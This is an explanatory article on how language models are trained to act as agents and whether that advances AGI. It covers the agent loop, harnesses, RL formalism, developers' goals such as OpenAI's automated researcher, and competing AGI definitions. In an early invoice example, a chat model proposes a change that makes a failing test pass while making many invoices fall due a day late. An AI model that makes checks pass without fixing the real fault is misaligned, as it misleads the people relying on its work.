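# Training Language Models to Act as Agents, and What It Says About Progress Toward General Intelligence

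## Language models, agents and general intelligence: the basic terms

A language model is a computer program that produces text. The chatbots that became popular after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 run on language models that developers trained mainly to reply well in conversation. Since about 2024, developers have also trained models to work as agents, systems that pursue a goal with tools such as a web browser or a command line. This agentic training teaches a model to carry out a task over many steps by acting, taking in the result, and choosing the next action.

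Many of these developers present the change as a step toward artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term roughly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but its definitions conflict, so a system could meet one while failing another.

### Predicting text, then answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large collection of writing and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, describes this stage as behaviour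 cloning, which means copying recorded behaviour, in this case people's writing.

The result is a base model, which continues documents. If the document is a complaint about a broken program, the model may continue it with a solution, but it may equally produce a second complaint from someone with the same problem, since both follow such posts on the web. Developers then use post-training to make the model answer requests. They train it on examples of requests with good replies, and then usually apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For chat models, the score has often come from a second model trained to predict which of two replies people prefer.

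Suppose a programmer maintains a small invoicing program. It has an automated test, a short piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the result with the right answer. The test checks that an invoice dated 31 January 2025 and payable in 30 days falls due on 2 March. The program gives 1 March, so the test fails. The programmer pastes the error message and the file that calculates due dates into a chat window and asks for a fix. The chat model gives the plausible diagnosis that the calculation is off by one and suggests adding a day. With that change the test passes, but every invoice whose 30 days do not run across the end of February now falls due a day late. The real fault is in another file, which the programmer did not paste into the chat, where a table of month lengths gives February 29 days in every year.

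A better chat model would output a request for more of the program. The programmer would look for the table, paste it in, apply the new suggestion, run the test again and report back. The work would get done, but the programmer would carry out every action.

### The agent loop

An agent given the same request can carry it out without the programmer present. The model receives the request and a description of the available tools, and it writes a command that runs the test. Software outside the model executes the command and adds the output to the text. The model uses this longer text to write a second command, which opens the file with the due-date calculation. The file refers to a table stored elsewhere, so the model writes another command to open the table and finds that it gives February 29 days. The model writes an edit that adds a correct leap-year rule, then reruns all the tests, not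 just the one that failed. Once they pass, it issues a command that ends the task.

An agent works in a loop of reading the situation, choosing an action, running it and reading the result. *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, a lecture by Lambert for a course on post-training, gives this loop in about a dozen lines of code. The program calls the model with the text so far. If the output contains no request for a tool, the program hands it to the user as the answer. Otherwise it executes each request, appends the results and calls the model again. In Lambert's words, "The model's only power is emitting tokens". This is true of both agents and chatbots, but some of an agent's tokens are commands that a program carries out.

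Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the usual definition of agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt how they act. This adaptation can be confused with training. In the invoice example, it happens entirely in the text. The weights stay the same from the first command to the last, and the agent acts differently only because the record the model reads has grown. Changing the weights in response to success or failure is training, which developers ordinarily do beforehand, over very many attempts.

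The loop lets an agent detect that its first idea was wrong, which it cannot do in a single reply. It also makes mistakes more serious. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that once a model can modify files or operate a desktop, a fabrication that would have been a false sentence in a chat becomes a concrete failure. A made-up file name, for example, wastes a minute in a chat reply but might cause data loss in a delete command.

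### Model, harness and product

People use "agentic" to describe a trained model, the software around it, and the product a company sells. Much of the confusion in arguments about agents comes from switching between these meanings.

The model is the set of weights, and the software around it is the harness, or scaffold. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as agentic LLM (large language model) = LLM + harness, while Lambert counts the tools separately. The harness holds the standing instructions and tool descriptions, and it runs the loop. When the record of a long task outgrows the context window, which is the amount of text the model can process at once, the harness shortens or summarises the record. The harness also sets permissions, such as which folders the agent may access, and may start other agents to work in parallel. A product combines a model and a harness with an interface, terms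 of use and a price. OpenAI has replaced the model underneath ChatGPT several times without changing the product's name, so a report that ChatGPT "became more agentic" could refer to new weights, a new tool, or both.

Harnesses differ in how much of the model's work they fix in advance. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training agents for software engineering, compares several. One, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a general command line. RepairAgent restricts which tools the model may use at each stage of a repair. Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence (find the fault, write a repair, check it) and still achieves competitive results. The owner of the invoicing program has no reason to care which harness produced the fix, but the difference matters a lot for claims about what the model can do. In Agentless, the people who wrote the pipeline chose the order of the steps,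 so a working product is weak evidence that the model inside it plans anything.

Lambert concludes that a benchmark score measures a model and its harness together, citing figures from Polar, a project at the chip company NVIDIA. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from public software projects, with automated tests to check each repair. The same model solved 3.8% of the tasks through Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and 34.6% through another harness, Qwen Code. After reinforcement learning inside each harness, it solved 26.4% through Codex and 35.2% through Qwen Code. The model hardly improved with Qwen Code, which it could already use well, so most of its gain with Codex seems to come from practice with unfamiliar software rather than new skill at repairing programs.

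### One step and many steps

Zhang and colleagues use the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning to state exactly how training for chat differs from training for action. The environment is everything outside the model that its actions can reach. The table gives the other terms, and its last column applies the vocabulary to software repair, following Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*.

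| Term | Meaning | One chat reply | An agent repairing the invoice program |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The full condition of the environment | The prompt | All files, the source code and the running processes |
| Observation | What reaches the model | The same prompt, complete | The problem report, then the output of each command |
| Action | What the model does in one step | The whole reply | One command, perhaps with some reasoning before it |
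| Policy | The rule that gives each possible action a probability | The model, applied to the prompt | The model, applied to the record so far |
| Reward | The score that training tries to raise | One score for the reply | 1 if the final repair passes the tests, 0 if not |
| Horizon | The largest number of steps | 1 | A limit that the designers set |

In the chat case, an episode begins with a prompt s₀. The model writes one reply a, a person or a program scores it, and the episode ends. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes the expected score, E[r(a)]. Zhang and colleagues call this a degenerate decision process, using the mathematical term for the simplest form of a general case. The horizon T equals 1, so the action has no later situation to influence.

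An agent's task is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken in it. "Partially observable" means that the model gets an observation oₜ that reveals only part of the state sₜ. The February table was on the disk from the start, but the model received its contents only when a command opened it. An action can either bring in information, as opening the table did, or alter the environment, as the edit did, after which the same test command returns a different output. Training now tries to raise E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)], the expected sum of the rewards over all steps, where γ is a number that can make later rewards count for less. In the set-up of Golubev and colleagues, every step but the last earns zero, so the sum depends on whether the final repair passes. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt,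 from the problem report to the last command.

In the survey's formulas, the agent chooses its action based on the current observation. Taken literally, this would mean that the agent forgets the table it opened by the time it returns to the due-date file. Golubev and colleagues write the policy as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of an action given the history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is closer to what most harnesses supply. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), another paper on training software agents, defines the state itself as that history, so nothing in the state is hidden and the process becomes fully observed. This changes only the formal description, because the model still picks its next command from the same record, which doesn't include the contents of unread files.

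A task has a single step if the model gets no feedback while it writes, even if it is writing a ten-page mathematical proof. One can treat every token of the proof as a separate decision, as Golubev and colleagues note, but the environment gives no feedback between tokens. The scorer can be a program or a person, since the survey classes both answers that a program can check and replies that people rate as one-step. A conversation of ten turns, however, has several steps, with the user's messages as observations. The one-step description therefore fits the way developers have scored replies in training, each by itself, but not everything that people do with a chatbot.

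In this vocabulary, "horizon" is measured in steps. The "time horizon" in forecasts of AI progress is a different quantity, measured in the hours a skilled person would need for the task.

### From prompted to trained agents

In the years after 2022, developers of agents broadly started with clever software and trained models later, but an early and prominent system does not fit this pattern. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only web browser for GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. The model could search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage or stop, and at each step it received a new written summary of the current state. The researchers explain that a model with only pre-training could not have used the browser because it had never learned the format of the commands. They therefore trained it on about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions with the same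 browser and about 21,500 human comparisons between answers. Judges preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. WebGPT was an agent trained to act, though only with one tool and on one type of question.

For a while, prompting made it look unnecessary to train language models to act as agents. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used Google's PaLM model without changing its weights, and placed one to six worked examples before the task. Each example alternated between a thought in plain language, an action and an observation, and the model continued the pattern. On ALFWorld, a text game, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. On a simulated web shop, it was 10 points higher. On questions that needed facts from several Wikipedia pages, the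 method got 27.4% correct, compared with 29.4% when the model reasoned without looking anything up. A frequent error was repeating the same thought and action endlessly.

It is doubtful that such prompts gave models any general ability to plan. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the parts of the prompt separately and found that neither alternating thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explained the results on tasks like ALFWorld. Performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and even trivial changes, such as using synonyms, could disrupt it. Results in the original ReAct paper had already suggested that training would work better than prompting. When Yao and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful trajectories, a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) outperformed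 every prompting method used on a model with 62 billion.

Auto-GPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, introduced the prompted approach to a wide audience. A user typed in a goal, and the software repeatedly called OpenAI's GPT-4 to split the goal into sub-tasks and work through them with access to the web and files. It quickly became famous, and almost as quickly became known for getting stuck in loops, running up bills and compounding its own errors. The harness kept the model working towards the goal, but the model often could not make good use of the extra steps.

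Better harnesses improved results. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced commands for viewing, editing and testing code that were designed specifically for language models. It solved 12.5% of the problems in SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes, far more than the best earlier result from models that could not interact with the code. A year later, Golubev and colleagues kept closely to this harness but changed the model's weights. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, solved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified, and its main problem was badly formed commands. Training on its own successful attempts raised its score to about 20%, and reinforcement learning on thousands of repair tasks raised it to 39%. Correct formatting probably explains much of the first gain, but the second is harder to explain that way, and it came without a stronger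 model to imitate.

The harness has remained important. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that agent design had moved away from training policies and toward prompts, tools and orchestration, and that the leading models in plain chat form still worked turn by turn. In a lecture later that year, Lambert treated tool use as a trained skill and said the leading developers were working mainly on reinforcement learning with feedback from environments. The two accounts describe different people's work, since most people who build agents cannot retrain a leading model the way its owner can.

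## What developers say they are training for

The companies that own the leading models say they train them to act in order to sell useful products, automate paid work, automate AI research and reach AGI. One agent can serve several of these purposes. For example, an agent that repairs an invoicing program while the programmer does something else is a useful product, and if the program's owner then stops paying a programmer, the agent has also automated paid work. It could do both without contributing to the design of the next model or matching people at most other cognitive work. Developers often move from one purpose to another within a page, so readers can easily mistake a claim about a product for a claim about AGI.

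### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had drawn up a five-level scale to track its progress. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, adds that an OpenAI spokesperson described the levels and that the company had shared them with employees at an all-hands meeting. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. Level 1 is chatbots, which converse; level 2 is reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do; level 3 is agents, which take actions; level 4 is innovators, which help with invention; and level 5 is organizations, meaning AI that does the work of a whole organization. OpenAI's leaders told staff that their systems were at level 1 and close to level 2.

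Accounts differ on whether this is a scale of AGI. Axios, citing Bloomberg, describes the definitions as five levels of artificial general intelligence. Goldman points out that the term doesn't appear in the list, and asks whether OpenAI would announce AGI at level 5, at level 4 or at a later, unlisted level. The accounts are compatible, since OpenAI may well have meant the scale to track progress toward AGI, but the list doesn't mark where AGI begins. Describing agents as the third of five steps to AGI therefore assumes that level 5 is AGI, which OpenAI didn't specify.

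The order of the levels is also doubtful. A numbered scale suggests that each level needs the one below it, but OpenAI's own WebGPT was operating a browser in 2021, a year before ChatGPT made chatbots popular. Organizations don't need the innovators ranked below them either, since a bakery can run for decades without inventing anything. Even in 2024, the line between reasoners and agents was blurred inside OpenAI. According to Axios, Reuters reported in the same week as Bloomberg on an OpenAI project called Strawberry, which aimed at models that could reason, plan ahead and carry out research independently. The scale is more convincing as a list of things OpenAI hoped to build, in roughly the order it expected to build them. Read that way, it is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders already regarded agents as an intermediate goal in mid-2024.

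Google DeepMind had proposed a different scale in a 2023 paper. Goldman lists its levels as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A system moves up the scale by performing better, relative to people, on a wide range of tasks, and the researchers rated the chatbots of the time as "emerging". No level is defined by taking actions. A system that takes actions has by definition reached the agent level of OpenAI's scale, but a developer using DeepMind's scale would have to show that training a model to act made it better at many kinds of task.

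### Useful products and paid work

When developers launch a model, they write mostly about what customers can do with it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for its flagship model, gives examples such as filling out online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar and installing software. OpenAI says it gave the model "targeted training for professional environments" so that it could carry out multi-step workflows and produce finished documents. Anthropic similarly described its new Claude Fable 5.1 model that week as setting a standard for coding, knowledge work and "long-running problem-solving tasks", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*.

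Companies that sell agents present them as an advance on chatbots. Swami Sivasubramanian, who leads work on agents at Amazon Web Services, told a reporter in 2025 that a chatbot will offer great ideas and "then be done". According to TRT World, which carried the interview, he sees the promise in systems that take a high-level goal, break it into steps and act on them.

When a developer trains a model to be a useful product, it also trains the model to leave some choices to a person. A model that never stopped to ask would be more autonomous, but few customers would want it to update their records. OpenAI says that Astra fills routine gaps in its instructions from context, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions.

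Automating paid work is a more ambitious purpose. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". So for OpenAI, automating most paid work and reaching AGI are nearly the same goal. The fifth level, AI that does the work of an organization, fits this definition well.

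In public, executives tend to describe the same prospect from the point of view of the person giving the orders. At re:Invent 2026, an Amazon Web Services conference, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that his company's next models would let people simply build ideas that once needed years and a full team (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026). He was describing a product for the person with the idea, but also the automation of work the team would have been paid to do. He did not mention AGI in the reported remarks, but he expected the models to be the smartest thing that humanity knows of in the universe.

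Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked work and general ability more explicitly in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described a future "powerful AI" that could complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself, asking for clarification when necessary, as a capable employee would. He treated the ability to act over long periods as one of several properties such a system must have, alongside expertise in many fields. He hoped for benefits mainly in medicine, science and economic development, so he valued agency for the work it would get done.

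### "Agentic intelligence" and "agentic general intelligence"

Some Chinese developers describe agency more as a kind of intelligence than as a product feature. Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the slogan "Open Agentic Intelligence". In the announcement, Moonshot wrote that the model "does not just answer; it acts", and gave as examples an analysis of salary data, a trip planned through 17 tool calls and a software project converted from one programming language to another. The model's technical report defines agentic intelligence as the ability to perceive, plan, reason and act autonomously in complex, changing environments.

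The announcement also presents acting as a way to get more training material, a reason that has little to do with customers. Pre-training depends on human writing, which Moonshot, borrowing a phrase from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, calls a finite "fossil fuel". The supply grows much more slowly than the available computing power. Moonshot's answer is to move to what the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton call the "era of experience", in which models learn increasingly from their own interactions and the resulting rewards. Moonshot says these rewards free models from the limits of human data and enable them to surpass human capabilities.

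That is a stronger claim than the rest of the announcement supports. Moonshot writes that it trained K2's use of tools largely on simulated tasks, with a language model judging the attempts against written criteria, so much of the experience came from situations that people and other models had constructed. Moonshot doesn't mention AGI in the announcement and is fairly modest about the model. It describes K2 as "reflex-grade", without long thinking, and says that a general agent also needs thinking and visual understanding, which it planned to add later. Moonshot therefore trained the model to act before training it to reason at length, the reverse of the order in OpenAI's levels.

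*GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, opens its introduction with the words "The pursuit of Artificial General Intelligence". It says that this pursuit requires rethinking efficiency and "the architecture of autonomous improvement", as well as larger models. The introduction ends with the hope of advancing "efficient, agentic general intelligence". The team defines neither artificial general intelligence nor agentic general intelligence, which share the initials AGI.

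The rest of the introduction, between those two sentences, contains all of its technical claims and covers narrower matters. The team wants to move from "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and lets the model write it, to "agentic engineering", in which the model handles a software project from end to end. It says the main bottlenecks are the amount of computation required and the difficulty of adapting to real software work. Its evidence is a set of tests of coding, reasoning and tool use, plus a simulation in which the model runs a vending-machine business for a year. The team doesn't argue that any of this is progress toward AGI, though it could be.

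Other large developers have made the same link, also briefly. When Alibaba's Qwen team released its Qwen3 models in April 2025, it called them a milestone on the way to AGI and superintelligence, and wrote that the field was moving from an era of training models to one of training agents. Google introduced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 as a model for the "agentic era" and presented its experiments with agents as part of building toward AGI. Google also wanted to build a product, a universal assistant that could act for its user. In announcements like these, developers present AGI as the goal of their whole programme and use the product to explain why customers should care about the release.

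### An automated AI researcher

OpenAI's most specific goal is to build AI that can do AI research. On a livestream in the autumn of 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI systems that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, states that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements" and was making strong progress toward the second.

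OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Fortune (2026) describes the more ambitious goal, the automated researcher of 2028, as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says this system would work under human supervision and make progress on both deep learning and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

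Agency matters for this goal because AI research requires a long series of actions. According to OpenAI, researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build the software to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add successful ideas to the main training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest. An agent could do much of this work, and the resulting model could then help with the next round. This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

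Among its reasons for wanting to automate research, OpenAI says that doing so could lower the price of advanced intelligence, and that the same system could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. But it adds that these reasons don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid RSI, and that it doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely. Companies rarely include such a warning when they state their goals. It suggests that OpenAI sees automating research as fundamentally different from building a better office assistant, even though it trains both systems in similar ways.

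OpenAI's figures also show the gap between an intern and a researcher. The company sorted its researchers' use of coding agents by type of work. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text the agents produced. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. To choose its own questions, the 2028 system will have to do the kind of work that OpenAI's researchers have so far used agents for least.

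Unlike the other purposes, this one has a date and at least a partial definition, but outsiders can't easily check it. OpenAI set the goal for September 2026, defined the intern, chose the measurements and announced the result. The company says that its measurement efforts are preliminary and that figures such as the amount of code written are hard to interpret.

### The retreat from the word AGI, and the return

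The term AGI is older than the companies that now use it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces it to a small community of researchers who kept working on general thinking machines when the rest of the field had lost interest. One of them, Ben Goertzel, says they expected machines to pass the human level eventually and regarded that level as "an arbitrary point". Since then, according to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, many people have come to use AGI to mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness. He thinks the first large language models were already general, though not very capable. So AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, but not by the newer ones.

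Under OpenAI's structure in 2024, its board decided when the company had attained AGI, and the licences and other commercial terms it had granted Microsoft, its largest partner, covered only technology from before that point. Goldman suggests this as one reason OpenAI might prefer to be careful with the term. The company could not announce AGI just to attract attention without also changing what Microsoft was entitled to.

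Over the following year or so, several executives distanced themselves from the term "AGI". Amodei had written in his 2024 essay that he found it imprecise and loaded with hype, and preferred "powerful AI". Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that companies claiming an AGI milestone are just gaming benchmarks, and that he would look for faster economic growth instead. Altman told CNBC in August 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5, that AGI was not a very useful term. Nadella's remark deserves some caution because Microsoft stood to lose rights if OpenAI made such a claim, but the complaint that the term lacks a clear definition is sound.

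Altman was still making that complaint in 2026. Days before the launch of Astra, he reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the end of Astra's press briefing on 3 September.

Brockman's claim at the briefing was more hedged than this slogan. He said that people might look back in a couple of years and ask when someone had created AGI, and that the answer would be about this time: "I think it might be about this model." Asianet Newsable, quoting The Verge, also reports him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual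 concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

Some press reports made stronger claims than the briefing did. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company said Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI, but this was the opinion of its president, Greg Brockman, and not a corporate position. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, attributed the claim to Brockman but dropped his hedging. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) was closer to the briefing. It reported that Brockman believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

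OpenAI's launch page makes no such claim. Its headline statement is that Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and AGI appears in the body of the page only in the names of the ARC-AGI tests. Business Standard also notes that the company did not make AGI a formal claim in its launch materials. Three days later, OpenAI's publication on automated research described AGI as the goal of its mission but did not suggest that the new model had reached it. One senior executive had returned to the word in speech, but the company's written documents did not apply it to Astra.

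The charter definition, as Business Standard explains, requires a system to be capable across many kinds of work and autonomous enough to do the work without a person directing every action. Astra went further toward autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. But "most economically valuable work" is a claim about the range of human jobs, and OpenAI's GDPval test is meant to measure part of that range. The results tables on OpenAI's launch page include no GDPval score. The claim therefore lacks its most obvious evidence, though the missing score doesn't prove that Astra did badly.

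Goertzel told Musser that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. He meant this as a criticism. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, though, the same remark could count in Astra's favour, because a system that does a skilled person's work faster may well outperform that person economically.

### Is "agentic" a marketing label?

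The word "agentic" invites similar suspicion. Computer scientists were studying software agents long before language models, and a company can call almost any product agentic. TRT World remarked in a November 2025 report that what makes a product agentic depends on who is selling it.

Two of the researchers in that report had worked on such systems for decades. Milind Tambe of Harvard University, who dates his field to a 1995 conference on multi-agent systems, was "amused" by the sudden popularity of the word "agentic". He said researchers in the 1990s used "agent" for software or robots that acted autonomously in an environment, sensing it, reacting and planning, and accepted that there was no perfect dividing line. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University objected to companies that call any action by a computer agentic, "including just looking things up on the web". Neither dismissed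 the technology, and Dietterich had no doubt about its immense possibilities.

Their objection holds for the idea, since Tambe's description from the 1990s would fit the agent that repairs the invoicing program almost word for word. It also holds for much of the marketing. TRT World quotes a report by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Boston Consulting Group, based on a survey of more than 2,000 executives, that describes agentic AI as systems that "can plan, act, and learn on their own". The claim about learning is wrong for most agents built on language models, because their weights stay fixed while they work.

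But the objection doesn't show that the models are unchanged. The GLM-5 team describes a stage of training on long records of agents at work, and a later stage of reinforcement learning specifically for agents, separate from the one for reasoning. The Kimi team describes a system that generated practice tasks with thousands of tools. Developers would not have needed any of this just to relabel a chatbot. Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who helped popularise "agentic", wanted a word for a broad spectrum of systems. In June 2024 he thought that articles using it were less likely to be "marketing fluff" because mainly technical people used the word. That reason has weakened as the word has spread. A prompted chat model in a good harness can carry the same label, so to find out whether a product reflects new training, a buyer would have to ask what the developer did to the weights.

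### What the statements are worth as evidence

Developers' statements are the best evidence of what they intend. OpenAI repeated the dates for its automated researcher almost a year after Pachocki first gave them, so the goal probably guides the company's decisions. A passing reference to AGI at the start of a technical report is weaker evidence, because it doesn't commit the developer to anything.

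All of these companies also have something to sell. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Astra appeared ahead of a planned stock-market listing, when cheaper Chinese models were affecting arguments about what OpenAI and Anthropic are worth. With the contractual trigger gone, Brockman, OpenAI's president, could talk about an "AGI era" to an audience that included investors without putting the agreement with Microsoft at risk. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman may still be right, but his commercial motive makes his statement weak evidence. The claim that learning from action will take models beyond the limits of human data is weak evidence too. Moonshot gave it as the reason for training K2 as it did, and would presumably have given the same reason if the training had produced a poor agent.

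## Whether general intelligence requires the ability to act

Training a model to act can be a step toward AGI only if acting is part of general intelligence or helps to produce it. Some definitions of AGI require the ability to act, so by those definitions a better agent is closer to AGI. Other definitions leave it out, and anyone who uses one of them has to show that training for action also improves something the definition includes, such as learning or reasoning.

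Early definitions of AGI differed on this point. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, quotes two of them. In 1997 Mark Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and that people could use wherever they would otherwise need human intelligence. A system could fit this description and act only when instructed. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term again for a book by Ben Goertzel, which described AGI as having "autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems it did not know about at its creation.

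### Definitions that require an agent

The most exact definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They took well-known informal definitions of intelligence, extracted what these had in common and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a similar rule that produces the agent's observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an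 environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all the environments in E.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of observations and actions and usually repeats the action that has earned the most reward would score higher. Planning also raises the score. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, which gives a small reward immediately, or climb, which gives no reward until it slides down on the next step. Resting for two steps earns less than a fifth as much reward as climbing and sliding, but an agent that considers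 only the next reward will rest.

Nobody can calculate Υ, because the set E is infinite and no program can compute K for every environment. Finding the shortest description would require running all the shorter candidates, but some of them never stop, and no general method can identify those. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close they are.

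The weights are open to dispute too. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance in decisions but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The choice of weights has large effects. For example, an employer who weighted environments by how often they occur at work would probably rank systems very differently.

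This definition requires little of an agent, however. An action is any symbol the system sends out, so a chat model's reply is an action, and a person's rating of it can be the reward. Legg and Hutter also allow that something might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any goal. They set this possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. That is a good reason to test intelligence through action, but a weaker reason to think that intelligence consists of action. It has no bearing on whether intelligence requires the ability to work for hours without supervision.

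OpenAI's charter requires much more independence, since its AGI must be "highly autonomous" as well as better than people at most paid work. In most jobs, a system would have to be autonomous to outperform people. If a programmer has to direct every step of a repair, the system has helped the programmer but hasn't outperformed anyone. Some paid work consists of answering questions, however, and a system could outperform people at that work without choosing any actions beyond its answers.

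A few researchers also treat self-improvement as a condition for general intelligence. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) places Auto-GPT and similar agents at level 1, above scripted automation. To reach level 2, a system must show improving capability for seven consecutive days in at least one domain. "Baby AGI" is level 3, and full AGI is level 4.

### Definitions that leave autonomy out

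*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and their colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes the opposite approach and rates capability separately from autonomy. Its capability scale, from "emerging" to "superhuman", measures performance, the "depth" of a system's capabilities, and generality, their "breadth", as quoted in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). A system is "competent" when it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. The autonomy scale runs from AI as a tool to AI as an agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people decide how much to allow. By this account, a system could reach AGI while its owners use it only as a consultant.

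Generality in *Levels of AGI* includes the ability to learn new skills, which matters a great deal for agents. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) builds on that scale, and its grid describes a general system as one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognitive abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Ten broad abilities, such as general knowledge, mathematics, visual processing and speed, count for 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. The score includes planning as one part of on-the-spot reasoning,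 but it doesn't include autonomy. The researchers say they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

On this measure GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain new information from recent experience. Weighting the abilities equally is a choice, and giving memory storage more weight than hearing would lower GPT-5's total. The separate scores are more informative than the total because they show which abilities a model lacks.

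Burnell, Morris, Legg and colleagues list ten faculties, including learning, memory and executive functions such as planning. They propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They want researchers to measure a system's "propensities", such as its willingness to take risks, separately from what it can do.

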